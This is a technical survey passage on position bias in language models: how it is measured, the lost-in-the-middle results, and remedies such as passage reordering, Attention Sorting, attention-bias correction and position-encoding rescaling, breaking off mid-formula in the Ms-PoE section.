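# Methods for reducing position bias in language models, and how they compare

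## What position bias is and how it is measured

Position bias is a change in a language model's answers or accuracy caused by where an item appears in the input, when the order of the items carries no meaning. Many prompts contain lists in no particular order. For example, a search assistant pastes twenty retrieved passages above the user's question, and an exam lists four candidate answers under the letters A to D. Language models often change their answers when such items are shuffled, though a careful reader would not.

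Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, describe two settings where position bias does harm. Developers rank models by their scores on multiple-choice exams, and a model that favours one answer letter can score well or badly for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Companies also build products in which one program fetches documents and a model answers from them, and a badly placed document may not help the model at all.

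### A formal definition

Take a question *q*, a set of *K* items, and an order π, meaning a permutation of the numbers 1 to *K*. A fixed template writes the question and the items into one prompt in the order π. Run the model over a large collection of such questions and count the share it gets right. Li and colleagues' requirement is then

accuracy under π ≈ accuracy under π′, for any two orders π and π′.

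A model has position bias when its accuracy depends on the position of the item that holds the answer. The items may be passages, which are separate texts for the model to draw on, or options, which are candidate answers. The gold passage is the one that contains the correct answer, and the gold option is the correct answer itself. The rest are distractors, which experimenters often pick to look relevant.

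This requirement is fairly lenient because it concerns a total. A model could still pass if each change of order made one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) call a model order-invariant only if it gives the same answer to each question under every order. Their strictest version also requires each option to keep the same probability. They can check this directly because a decision model returns probabilities over a given set of options in a single pass, without writing text.

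With passages, the usual trouble is neglect: the prompt is long, and the model makes poor use of some stretch of it. With options, it is preference. The options are short and sit right next to the question, so the model is unlikely to have missed one, but it favours certain places when it chooses. In Li and colleagues' tests most models did best on passages at the two ends of the prompt, whereas on options the first place generally came out well ahead. Their most extreme case was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the gold option moved from A to B in prompts that began with five worked examples. (The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so this test cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first line.)

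### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test for passages in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer that human annotators had found in a Wikipedia paragraph, which served as the gold passage. The distractors were the Wikipedia excerpts that a retrieval program rated most relevant to the question among those containing none of the annotated answers. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of them gold, with the distractors in decreasing order of relevance and the question at the end. The experimenters then changed only the position of the gold passage. They counted a model's answer as correct if it contained any of the annotated answers.

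They also tested each model with no passages, so that it had to answer from memory, and with only the gold passage. The table shows percent accuracy with 20 passages. Its last column is the position gap, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across the tested positions of the gold passage.

| Model | No passages | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold alone | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
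| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 4.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the gold passage in tenth place than with no passages at all. The pattern is named for its curve, which is high at both ends and low in between. A model can have a small gap in the last column and still be hurt by distractors. Even at its best position, Anthropic's Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower than with the gold passage alone, but its gap is small because the distractors hurt it about equally at every position.

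The dip in the middle remained when Liu, Lin and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. This removed one reason to trust the top of the list, which is that search results normally come sorted. The dip also remained with randomly chosen distractors, which are much easier to dismiss, and in GPT-4 on a sample of 500 questions. Versions of the same models that accept longer prompts did no better on prompts short enough for both versions.

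Another variant of the test removes natural language. The prompt is a list of up to 300 pairs of random character strings, and the model must return the partner of a given string. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the long-prompt version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was at the worst position in the list. So some models show position bias even in plain lookup, which doesn't require interpreting meaning.

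The effect is now smaller in large models. In a similar 20-passage test in English, with randomly drawn distractors, Li and colleagues measured gaps of 2 to 3 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. But *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes recent models that fail most grade-school maths problems placed in the middle of a long prompt.

### Tokens, attention and the signal for position

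Several of the remedies change the inside of the model, and they need four ideas.

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer each token's list takes in information from other tokens, and the attention weight is the share of a token's reading that the model gives to each token it can see. To compute the shares, the layer derives two further lists from each token, a query and a key. It compares token *m*'s query with token *n*'s key by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, which gives a large number when the two lists resemble each other. It then converts these scores into shares that sum to one, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) sets out:

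weight of *n* for *m* = exp(qₘ·kₙ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₘ·kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. Because the shares sum to one, any extra weight on one passage reduces the total weight on the others. A layer makes this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads.

Causal attention lets each token use information only from itself and the tokens before it. It goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Causal attention makes order matter even among unrelated passages. Tokens in the third passage can use information from the first two but not from the fourth, and when the question comes last, the model processes every passage without access to the question. Every later token can use information from the early ones, which several theories treat as the origin of the advantage at the start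 of the prompt.

Liu, Lin and colleagues offer suggestive evidence about this rule. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, a model whose first half reads in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points across positions on prompts no longer than those in its training, but the dip returned on longer prompts. They also printed the question both before and after the material, so that a model under the causal rule could use the question while processing the material. This made lookup in the random strings nearly perfect but hardly changed the curve for real passages.

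The formula above does not include a token's position, so designers add a position encoding, a signal that gives the model this information. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls the rotary form the predominant one. Rotary encoding takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison between two arrows depends on the angle between them, so for tokens at positions 7 and 10, only the difference of 3 enters the score. Some pairs turn quickly, which helps separate nearby tokens, while others turn so slowly that they barely change over a long text.

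Many researchers hold that this encoding makes attention fade with distance and so favours the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this fading and the causal rule as the two usual explanations for the U-shaped curve. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Google DeepMind, 2024) argues, however, that fading is unlikely to be the main reason the encoding works. In Gemma 7B, the fast-turning pairs built attention patterns tied to position, while the slow ones seemed to carry meaning. This leaves open whether the encoding also tilts a model towards recent text.

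### Four measures and a worked example

Three other measures are in common use besides the position gap. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy over all orders tested. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under every order tested. The flip rate is the share of pairs of orders for which the model gives different answers to the same question.

Suppose a model answers three questions four times each, with the correct option placed at A, B, C and D in turn. On question 3, it picks the same wrong answer every time.

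| | Gold at A | Gold at B | Gold at C | Gold at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |

Nine of the twelve answers are right, so average accuracy is 75%. Only question 1 is answered correctly in every order, so worst-case accuracy is 33%. The position gap is 100 minus 33, or 67 points. The flip rate is calculated over the six pairs that the four orders make. Question 1 never flips, question 2 flips in the three pairs that include D, and question 3 flips in the four pairs that compare A or B with C or D. The flip rate is the average of 0/6, 3/6 and 4/6, or 39%.

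These measures can give very different results. Suppose a model answers four questions and fails each one at exactly one position of the gold option, a different position for each question. Accuracy is 75% at every position, so the position gap is zero, yet worst-case accuracy is also zero and the flip rate is 50%. The position gap detects a preference only when it holds across many questions. The flip rate doesn't detect consistent errors, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero, the best possible value.

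Two other measures in the literature are easy to confuse with these. Ma and colleagues use worst-position accuracy, the lowest accuracy at any single position, which is 75% in the four-question example, where worst-case accuracy is zero. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) uses a sensitivity gap, the difference in accuracy between the most helpful and most harmful orders, which are chosen separately for each question using the right answer. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 71.7% with the most harmful orders to 94.6% with the most helpful. Across five question sets and two models, the sensitivity gaps ranged from about 13 to 75 points, but they can't be compared with position gaps.

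Worst-case accuracy also depends on how many orders the experimenter tests. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so nobody tests them all for long lists. Liu, Go and colleagues test *K* orders for *K* options, with each option appearing in each position exactly once. The model might have answered a question wrongly in an order they didn't test, so the measured figure can overstate worst-case accuracy but can't understate it.

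### How much of a gap is chance

A highest-minus-lowest measure is above zero even for an unbiased model, because noise makes the five scores differ and the measure picks out the two extremes. For example, with 500 questions per position and a true accuracy of 80%, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 points. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tabulates how far the best of several equally good candidates should rise above its true value by luck. For five independent, normally distributed scores, this works out to 1.16 standard errors. The lowest score should fall equally far below, so an unbiased model has an expected gap of about 2.3 standard errors, or 4 points.

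Most experiments reuse the same questions at every position, which lowers the gap expected by chance. A hard question tends to be hard wherever the gold item is placed, so the scores at different positions are correlated, and the variation they share cancels out when one is subtracted from another. If the correlation were 0.75, for instance, the chance gap would halve to about 2 points. Li and colleagues' passage test uses the same 500 questions at each of five positions, so gaps of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence of bias.

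Two methods get around this problem. Ma and colleagues shuffle each question's results among the positions, which preserves the difficulty of the questions but removes any link between result and position. They call a curve flat if its spread is no larger than the spread after shuffling. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compares the start of the prompt with the middle, and the end with the middle, instead of comparing the highest score with the lowest. It uses 800 questions and moves only the gold passage, so each difference averages zero when there is no bias. For one Transformer, it reports an advantage of 5.2 points at the start, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 7.2.

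Flip rates also need a baseline, because models in everyday use choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) measured this by running identical prompts twice on ten models. Three of them changed their answer 13 to 16% of the time, and only six of the ten flipped significantly more often when the order of the labels changed.

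### Six approaches and the cause each assumes

The published remedies start from different ideas of what goes wrong.

- Reordering the prompt takes the model's uneven reading as given. The fault lies in putting the important passages where the model reads badly.
- Correcting attention assumes that the attention weights mix relevance with a push from position, which one can estimate and remove, or weaken by adjusting the position encoding.
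- Retraining puts the blame on the training examples. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that they rarely show a model that any position can hold the crucial fact. Ma and colleagues add that examples with the most tempting distractors first teach it to discount the start.
- Averaging over orders treats each answer as a judgement of content plus an error from the order, and expects the errors to cancel.
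- Making the model unable to see the order locates the cause in the design itself: causal attention and position encoding treat items differently according to their place.
- Working in steps assumes that the model has too much to do at once when it must find the evidence among distractors and answer from it in the same pass.

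## Moving the key passages to where the model looks

Reordering takes the least work and compute of these remedies because it changes only the prompt. In the lost-in-the-middle experiment, moving the gold passage from tenth place to first raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 22 points, with no training and no second call to the model. The simplest version is a line of code that sorts the passages before adding them to the prompt, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't see.

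Reordering helps only if the developer knows which positions the model favours and those positions stay the same from one question to the next. The developer also needs some signal, before the model answers, of which passages matter. Retrieved passages usually come with one, because the search program that found them gives each a relevance score. Reordering is mostly useful for passages because there is no such signal for exam options, where a score that identified the correct option would already be the answer.

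### Which order to use

Search programs normally list the most relevant passage first. One popular alternative puts the best passages at both ends and the weakest in the middle. In the version in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), passages with odd ranks fill the list from the front and those with even ranks fill it from the back, so seven passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 6, 4, 2. *AutoRAG* (2024), a paper on a tool for tuning search-and-answer systems, has a variant that prints the most relevant passage twice, at the start and at the end. A simpler rule reverses the search order, so the most relevant passage comes last, beside the question.

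These rules guess at the model's preference. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measure it instead. Their method, AttnRank, has two stages:

1. Run the model on a few hundred sample prompts with the same number of passages. In the shallowest layer, record how much attention the question's tokens give to the passage in each position, and average the results into a profile.
2. For each new question, put the passage with the highest search score in the position with the highest average attention, the second-best passage in the position with the second-highest, and so on.

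The researchers use the shallowest layer because they expect attention there to depend more on position and less on content. In their tests, using profiles from the shallowest layers also led to the most accurate answers. About 400 samples were often enough for a stable profile, which the developer can reuse for every later question. The first stage requires access to attention weights, which rules out most commercial models.

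The profile was high at both ends and low in the middle for all ten models they tested, a shape they call the attention basin. The basin disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the passages ran together. The preference therefore depends on the prompt's layout as well as the model, so a developer who changes the template would be wise to measure it again.

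To connect attention with accuracy, Yi and colleagues gave models two gold passages and one irrelevant passage in all six possible orders. Models did better in the orders where the gold passages drew the most attention, and sometimes better than with no irrelevant passage. Yi and colleagues also compared AttnRank with four other orders on two sets of questions that require facts from several passages. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, in percent, with five retrieved passages per question.

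| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

AttnRank beat random order by about 2 points. The both-ends rule did no better than shuffling, while putting the most relevant passage last achieved just under half of AttnRank's gain on the first set and nearly all of it on the second. Yi and colleagues describe AttnRank as being as good as or better than that simple rule throughout, but in their results for individual models it scored lower in 4 of 20 comparisons. The margin was also small when they reordered worked examples in a prompt for tracking what a customer wants during a dialogue. AttnRank scored 47.2%, most relevant last 46.9% and random order 45.6%.

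### Attention Sorting

All the orders above rely on the search program's ranking. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models*, take the relevance signal from the model itself. They noticed that passages near the end of a long prompt drew more attention than earlier ones, whatever they contained. But a gold passage drew much more attention than a distractor in the same position, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. Their procedure uses that difference:

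1. Put the passages in the prompt in any order and have the model produce the first token of its answer.
2. For each passage, add up the attention weights from that token to all the passage's tokens, over every head and layer.
3. Sort the passages in ascending order of these sums, so that the one with the most attention comes last.
4. Repeat the first three steps as often as desired.
5. Have the model write its full answer from the final order.

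One sort may not be enough. Suppose there are five passages, a distractor in position *p* draws *p* units of attention, and the gold passage draws 2.6 times as much as a distractor in the same position. The gold passage starts first and draws 2.6 units, while the distractors behind it draw 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first sort moves it only one place, to second. There it draws 5.2 units, more than any distractor, so the second sort puts it last.

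Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method on biographies of fictional people, so that models could not answer from memory. Each question asked for one fact about one person, such as a birthplace, and the other biographies in the prompt were distractors. The longest prompts had 30,000 tokens and held about 180 passages. One open model with extra training on questions about long documents recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to the long prompt after only two sorts, and matched Anthropic's Claude-2. Two models without that training kept improving through five sorts and more than doubled their accuracy.

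They also tried dropping the passages that drew little attention. This helped somewhat after one round of sorting and hardly at all after several, though it would reduce the compute needed to produce the final answer.

Sorting the passages adds computation. Under causal attention, a new order changes what the model computes for almost every token, so each sort requires the model to process the prompt again. With five sorts and a final answer, the model processes 30,000 tokens six times.

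### Correcting the attention and sorting once

In the five-passage example, a single sort could replace repeated sorting if each passage's attention were first divided by what a distractor would draw in the same position. The gold passage would then score 2.6 and the others 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer raised this possibility in a footnote, but they doubted that one estimate of position's effect on attention would carry over between tasks, or even between questions.

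Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested the shortcut with a fresh estimate for every prompt. (An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.) Since nearly all the passages are distractors, their attention shows how much each part of the prompt draws by position alone. The method sets aside the passages with the most attention, which probably include the gold one, and splits the prompt into 20 or 40 stretches. It takes the mean or median attention in each stretch and joins these values into a curve. It then subtracts the curve from each passage's attention, or divides by it, and sorts once. (The next section covers methods that subtract positional attention inside the model and leave the passages where they are.)

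The test used the same kind of invented biographies, with about 166 passages in 28,000 tokens and 600 questions per model. Both models are versions of Meta's Llama 2 with an extended prompt limit. The table shows percent accuracy.

| | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort with correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

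For the first model, one uncorrected sort already moved the gold passage to an average position of 164.9 out of about 166, which left almost no room for the correction to improve it. The second model has a strong bias towards the end of the prompt. The correction added 8.7 points for this model but closed only 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times.

Tang and colleagues chose the settings for the correction on the same questions they used to score it. That should favor the corrected version, which makes its shortfall against five sorts more convincing. They conclude that repeated sorting must do more than remove position bias. They may be right, but their curve is also rough. The settings chosen for the second model split the prompt into 40 stretches of about four passages each, and an average over four passages is noisy. Correction would also fail if the model could hardly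 distinguish the gold passage from a distractor when the passages were far from the end. The five-passage example assumes a ratio of 2.6 at every position, but a real model's ratio may vary. Repeated sorting gives the model another chance each time the gold passage moves to a better position.

Both models date from 2023 and are based on a model built for prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Sorting the passages five times raised their scores by 23 and 35 points because such models use long prompts badly. Current models use them better, so they have much less to gain from sorting.

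### Favoured positions differ from model to model

The both-ends rule relies on the U-shaped curve being general. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) tested five open models in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, with 2,000 questions per language. Each prompt held one gold passage among randomly chosen distractors. Averaged over the languages, the models scored as follows, in percent.

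| Model | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.6 | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.9 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 57.3 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 80.8 | 77.7 | 74.8 |

Moving the gold passage from first to last raises DeepSeek's score by 6 points, lowers Llama's by 6, and makes almost no difference for Qwen and Mistral. The effect varied more between models than between languages, so a developer can measure a model once and use the result in several languages. But no single ordering rule suits all five models. Models that take images as well as text may need a different rule, since *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that they mainly favour early passages.

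Menschikov and colleagues also printed a relevance score beside each passage, 1 for the gold passage and 0 for the rest, and told the model to use the scores. Average accuracy fell from 72.1% without scores to 69.5% with them. When they gave every passage a 0, including the gold one, accuracy fell to 61.0%.

The result is a warning against this kind of hint, but the harm varied widely by language. With correct scores, Vietnamese lost 9.5 points, almost three quarters of the drop, while English lost 0.3. The instructions also told the model to say it had no answer if no passage scored high enough. A model that followed them should have declined when every passage was marked 0, so the test with false scores partly measured whether the model followed instructions. Some of the harm from correct scores may also come from the longer instructions and the option to decline.

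A model's preferred position can also change with the material. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, placed the gold passage in every position of lists of five and ten. With five passages and questions that people had typed into Google, Mixtral scored 6.8% higher when the gold passage came last than when it came first, while Llama 2 scored 12.5% lower. The distractors in those tests were passages that a search program had picked as relevant. With random distractors, the gaps shrank to 2.0% and 1.2%. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 did best with the gold passage in second, third or fourth place, so the both-ends rule would put the two most relevant passages in its two worst positions.

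### Reordering real search results

In most of these experiments someone places a known gold passage. A working system has only the search program's ranking, which can be wrong. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, asked whether reordering still helps under those conditions. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages and a model answers from them.)

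They first measured how distracting each distractor was by showing a model the question with only that passage and telling it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway, and a passage above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor. More than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the ten passages that their stronger search programs ranked highest. Better search made this worse, because a program that is good at finding relevant text also finds text that only looks relevant.

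Hard distractors also have a stronger effect in good positions. In lists of five passages given to Qwen 2.5 7B, a hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36 to 44% at the ends and 28 to 34% in the middle. Its position affected accuracy much less than its presence did. With the gold passage first, second or fourth, accuracy averaged 79.9% without a hard distractor, 73.8% with one in the middle and 72.5% with one at the end.

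For the main test, Cuconasu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three collections and arranged the retrieved passages in five ways. One ordering worked like AttnRank but used accuracy instead of attention, putting the top-ranked passage wherever the model had done best with a gold passage. Another kept the top-ranked passages out of the positions where distractors did the most harm. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the collections, with the five passages from the strongest search program. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the answers.

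| Model | Most relevant first | Most relevant last | Random | Best passages in best positions | Top-ranked passages in least distracting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of the orders differed from random shuffling by a statistically significant amount. Results with ten passages were similar. They found one exception among the other search programs they tried with Qwen, where putting the best passages in the best positions scored 71.0% against 68.9% for shuffling. They attribute the general lack of difference to gains and losses cancelling out. The search program ranks both gold passages and hard distractors highly, so an ordering that moves one into a favoured position tends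 to move the other there too.

This is compatible with the finding by Hutter and colleagues that position bias is greater among relevant-looking distractors. They knew which passage was gold and moved only that one, so their result shows how much a perfect relevance signal could gain, while Cuconasu and colleagues measured the gain from an ordinary one. A stronger ranking program could narrow the difference, but many of the strongest are language models that read the whole list and have position bias themselves. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) is an attempt to reduce that bias.

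### What defenders of reordering can answer

The test on real search results could show little benefit from any ordering. In a list of five, Qwen's accuracy varied by only 3.7 points as the gold passage moved among weak distractors, and the Llama models' accuracy varied less. Several of the top passages often contained the answer, so any order would put one of them in a good position. The passages also added little for the largest Llama model, which averaged about 72% accuracy over the three collections without any passages, against 74 to 75% with five. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* does report larger gains from the both-ends order on longer lists.

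They can also object to random shuffling as the baseline, since most systems leave passages in search order. With the strongest search program, shuffling beat search order for all four models, with both five and ten passages. Putting the most relevant passage last beat search order in seven of those eight comparisons, by an average of 1.3 points across all eight. Yi and colleagues also found advantages for this order, of 0.9 and 1.7 points. The differences are small and the eight comparisons use the same questions, but a prompt must have some order and reversing a list takes almost no computation. DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 differed enough in the multilingual study that developers should still try both orders on the model they use.

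Attention Sorting is an alternative that doesn't depend on the search ranking, but its large gains come from invented biographies, where only one passage mentions the person in the question. Hutter and colleagues examined Llama 2's attention across lists of five passages. When the distractors were random, the gold passage drew the most attention wherever it was placed, but attention followed it less closely when the distractors looked relevant. In that case, sorting by attention would sometimes move a distractor to the end of the prompt, the same error that occurs when sorting by search rank.

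The possible gain from reordering passages is also shrinking as models improve. Li and colleagues found low position bias in thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. When accuracy barely varies with position, no order has much advantage over another.

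## Correcting attention and position signals inside the model

Reordering depends on knowing which passages are important. A second approach treats a model's weak positions as a fault of the architecture and corrects the attention weights or the position signal directly. It should therefore work whatever order the passages come in. It requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

### Why the ends of a prompt gain influence

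The case for this approach starts with the effect of stacking many layers of causal attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace how much of each token's content comes from each token in the prompt. In one layer, these shares are the attention weights. Over several layers, they are the product of the layers' attention matrices, because a token that attends to its neighbour also takes in whatever the neighbour attended to one layer earlier.

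If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier tokens, then after one layer a third of the last token's content comes from each token. Half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so in the next layer the first token reaches the last one both directly and through the second. The first token's share of the last token's content rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three.

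Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every token's content approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. The proof covers a network made only of attention layers, with one head each and no position encoding, and it assumes that the learned matrices stay within a fixed size. It also relies on the fact that the attention formula never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero.

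Distance decay has the opposite effect. ALiBi, an alternative to rotary encoding, lowers each attention score by *m* times the distance between the two tokens. Over *t* layers, the influence of a token *x* places back is then proportional, up to constant factors, to

C(*t* + *x*, *x*) · e^(−*mx*)

The first factor counts the routes information can take to travel *x* places through the layers, and the second penalizes distance. Influence peaks at a distance of about *t* / (e^*m* − 1). With *m* = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back for ten layers and about 285 for thirty. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for rotary encoding, with a much weaker decay, assuming the model uses only the slowest-turning pair of entries.

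These results explain a pull towards each end of the prompt, but not the U-shaped curve. The formula has a single peak, so if the peak falls inside the prompt, influence is highest there and lower at both ends. In Wu and colleagues' small trained networks, the U-shape appeared only when the training examples favoured the first and last positions.

Real models also have a feature that this theory leaves out. Each layer adds its output to the token's existing content instead of replacing it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore describe a layer as

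R = (1 − λ) · I + λ · A

where A is the table of attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the strength of attention relative to what the token carries over. The table returns to the three tokens and shows where the last token's content comes from, in percent.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1), 2 layers | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| Attention only (λ = 1), 3 layers | 79 | 18 | 4 |
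| Half carried over (λ = ½), 2 layers | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| Half carried over (λ = ½), 3 layers | 45 | 25 | 30 |

When half the content is carried over, two layers are enough to produce a U-shape. The last token keeps much of its own content and the first token benefits from all the indirect routes, but the middle token has neither advantage.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that adding layers of causal attention shifts influence towards the start of the text, while a lower λ, or a position encoding that favours recent tokens, shifts it towards the end. They assume that, for any point in the text, an earlier token gives at least as large a share of its attention to the text before that point as a later token does. This held almost exactly in the models they checked. They also revise the result about unlimited depth, showing that the first token dominates only if the sum of the λ values grows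 without bound as layers are added.

They then measured λ in every layer of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, and compared each position's predicted influence with an estimate of its real influence, based on how strongly the probability of the model's next word responds to small changes in the token at that position. They measured the mismatch as the average distance, as a share of the prompt's length, that influence would have to move for the prediction to match the estimate. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mismatch averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured values of λ.

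The fit is close, but it doesn't show that the architecture alone produces the curve, because the λ values come from trained models, as do the tables of attention weights for models with rotary encoding. The main tests also used 256 tokens of ordinary web text, where the most recent words naturally matter most for predicting the next one. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy on gold passages to future work.

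### Measuring each position's pull and subtracting it

A correction doesn't need to wait for a settled theory if the bias can be measured. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assume that the attention a passage receives is a simple sum:

attention(passage, *k*) = relevance(passage) + bias(*k*) + noise

where *k* is the passage's position. To estimate the bias, they put the same meaningless dummy passage at each position in turn and record the attention it gets. Subtracting the dummy's attention from the real passage's attention at the same position leaves the relevance, plus a constant that is the same for every passage.

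Suppose a prompt has four passages of equal length and the third is gold. The numbers are in arbitrary units.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the real passage | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Attention to the dummy | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Attention after correction | 4.7 | 4.7 | 12.8 | 4.7 |

Before the correction, the gold passage ranks third of four. To get the last row, the method turns the differences into shares and divides the original total of 27 units according to those shares:

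share of passage *k* = exp(difference*ₖ* / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(differenceⱼ / *T*)

The setting *T* controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best passage. The example uses *T* = 3, which gives the gold passage 48% of the attention. Lowering *T* to 1 would raise that share to 87%. Within each passage, the method multiplies every token's weight by the same number, so the tokens keep their relative importance.

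Treating attention as the sum of relevance and position bias is a rough approximation. If it held exactly, a passage that draws more attention than another at one position would do so at every position. Hsieh and colleagues found this for 72% of the pairs they checked. Multiplying relevance and bias instead of adding them fitted about equally well. If they do multiply, subtracting the dummy's attention would leave some of the bias, because a relevant passage would gain more from a favoured position than the dummy does.

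Even so, the correction helped identify gold passages that the raw weights missed. The test used Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and placed the gold passage in the middle of 20. Ranking passages by raw attention put the gold one in the top three for 21% of questions, compared with 15% by chance. Ranking by corrected attention raised this to 68%.

Hsieh and colleagues then tested the corrected weights in two 7-billion-parameter models, using real Google questions and the invented biographies from the Attention Sorting experiments, with 10 or 20 passages. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the gold passage was in the middle, and it improved in 22 of 24 comparisons over all positions. Correcting the weights also added to the gains from reordering. But the number of extra runs through the model grows with the number of passages, since the dummy must be tried in every position. Attention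 Sorting needs only one run per sort, regardless of the number of passages.

### Shrinking the distances

Other methods change the position signal before the model computes attention, so they don't need to measure the bias for each prompt. If rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance, making distant tokens appear closer should help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also called *Found in the Middle*, divide every position number by a ratio *r* before the encoding turns it into an angle. With *r* = 1.5, two tokens 3,000 places apart are encoded as if they were 2,000 places apart.

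Using one ratio for the whole model helped only slightly. On questions with ten passages, a ratio of 1.5 raised Vicuna-7B's average accuracy from 62.1% to 63.1%, and a ratio of 2.5 lowered it to 58.0%. Larger ratios produce fractional positions that did not occur in the model's training. The direction of the bias changed as the theory of fading predicts. When a ratio of 0.5 doubled all distances, the model scored 68% with the gold passage last and 56% with it first. At 2.5, it did slightly better with the gold passage first than last.

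Zhang and colleagues' method, multi-scale positional encoding or Ms-PoE, gives each attention head its own ratio. Some heads attend to the relevant passage wherever it is, while others attend mostly to the two ends of the prompt. To tell them apart, the method counts the share of tokens that receive at least three times the average attention from the prompt's last token. It treats a high share as a sign that a head can find relevant text, and ranks the *n* heads in each layer from the highest share to the lowest. The head in place *i* then gets the ratio

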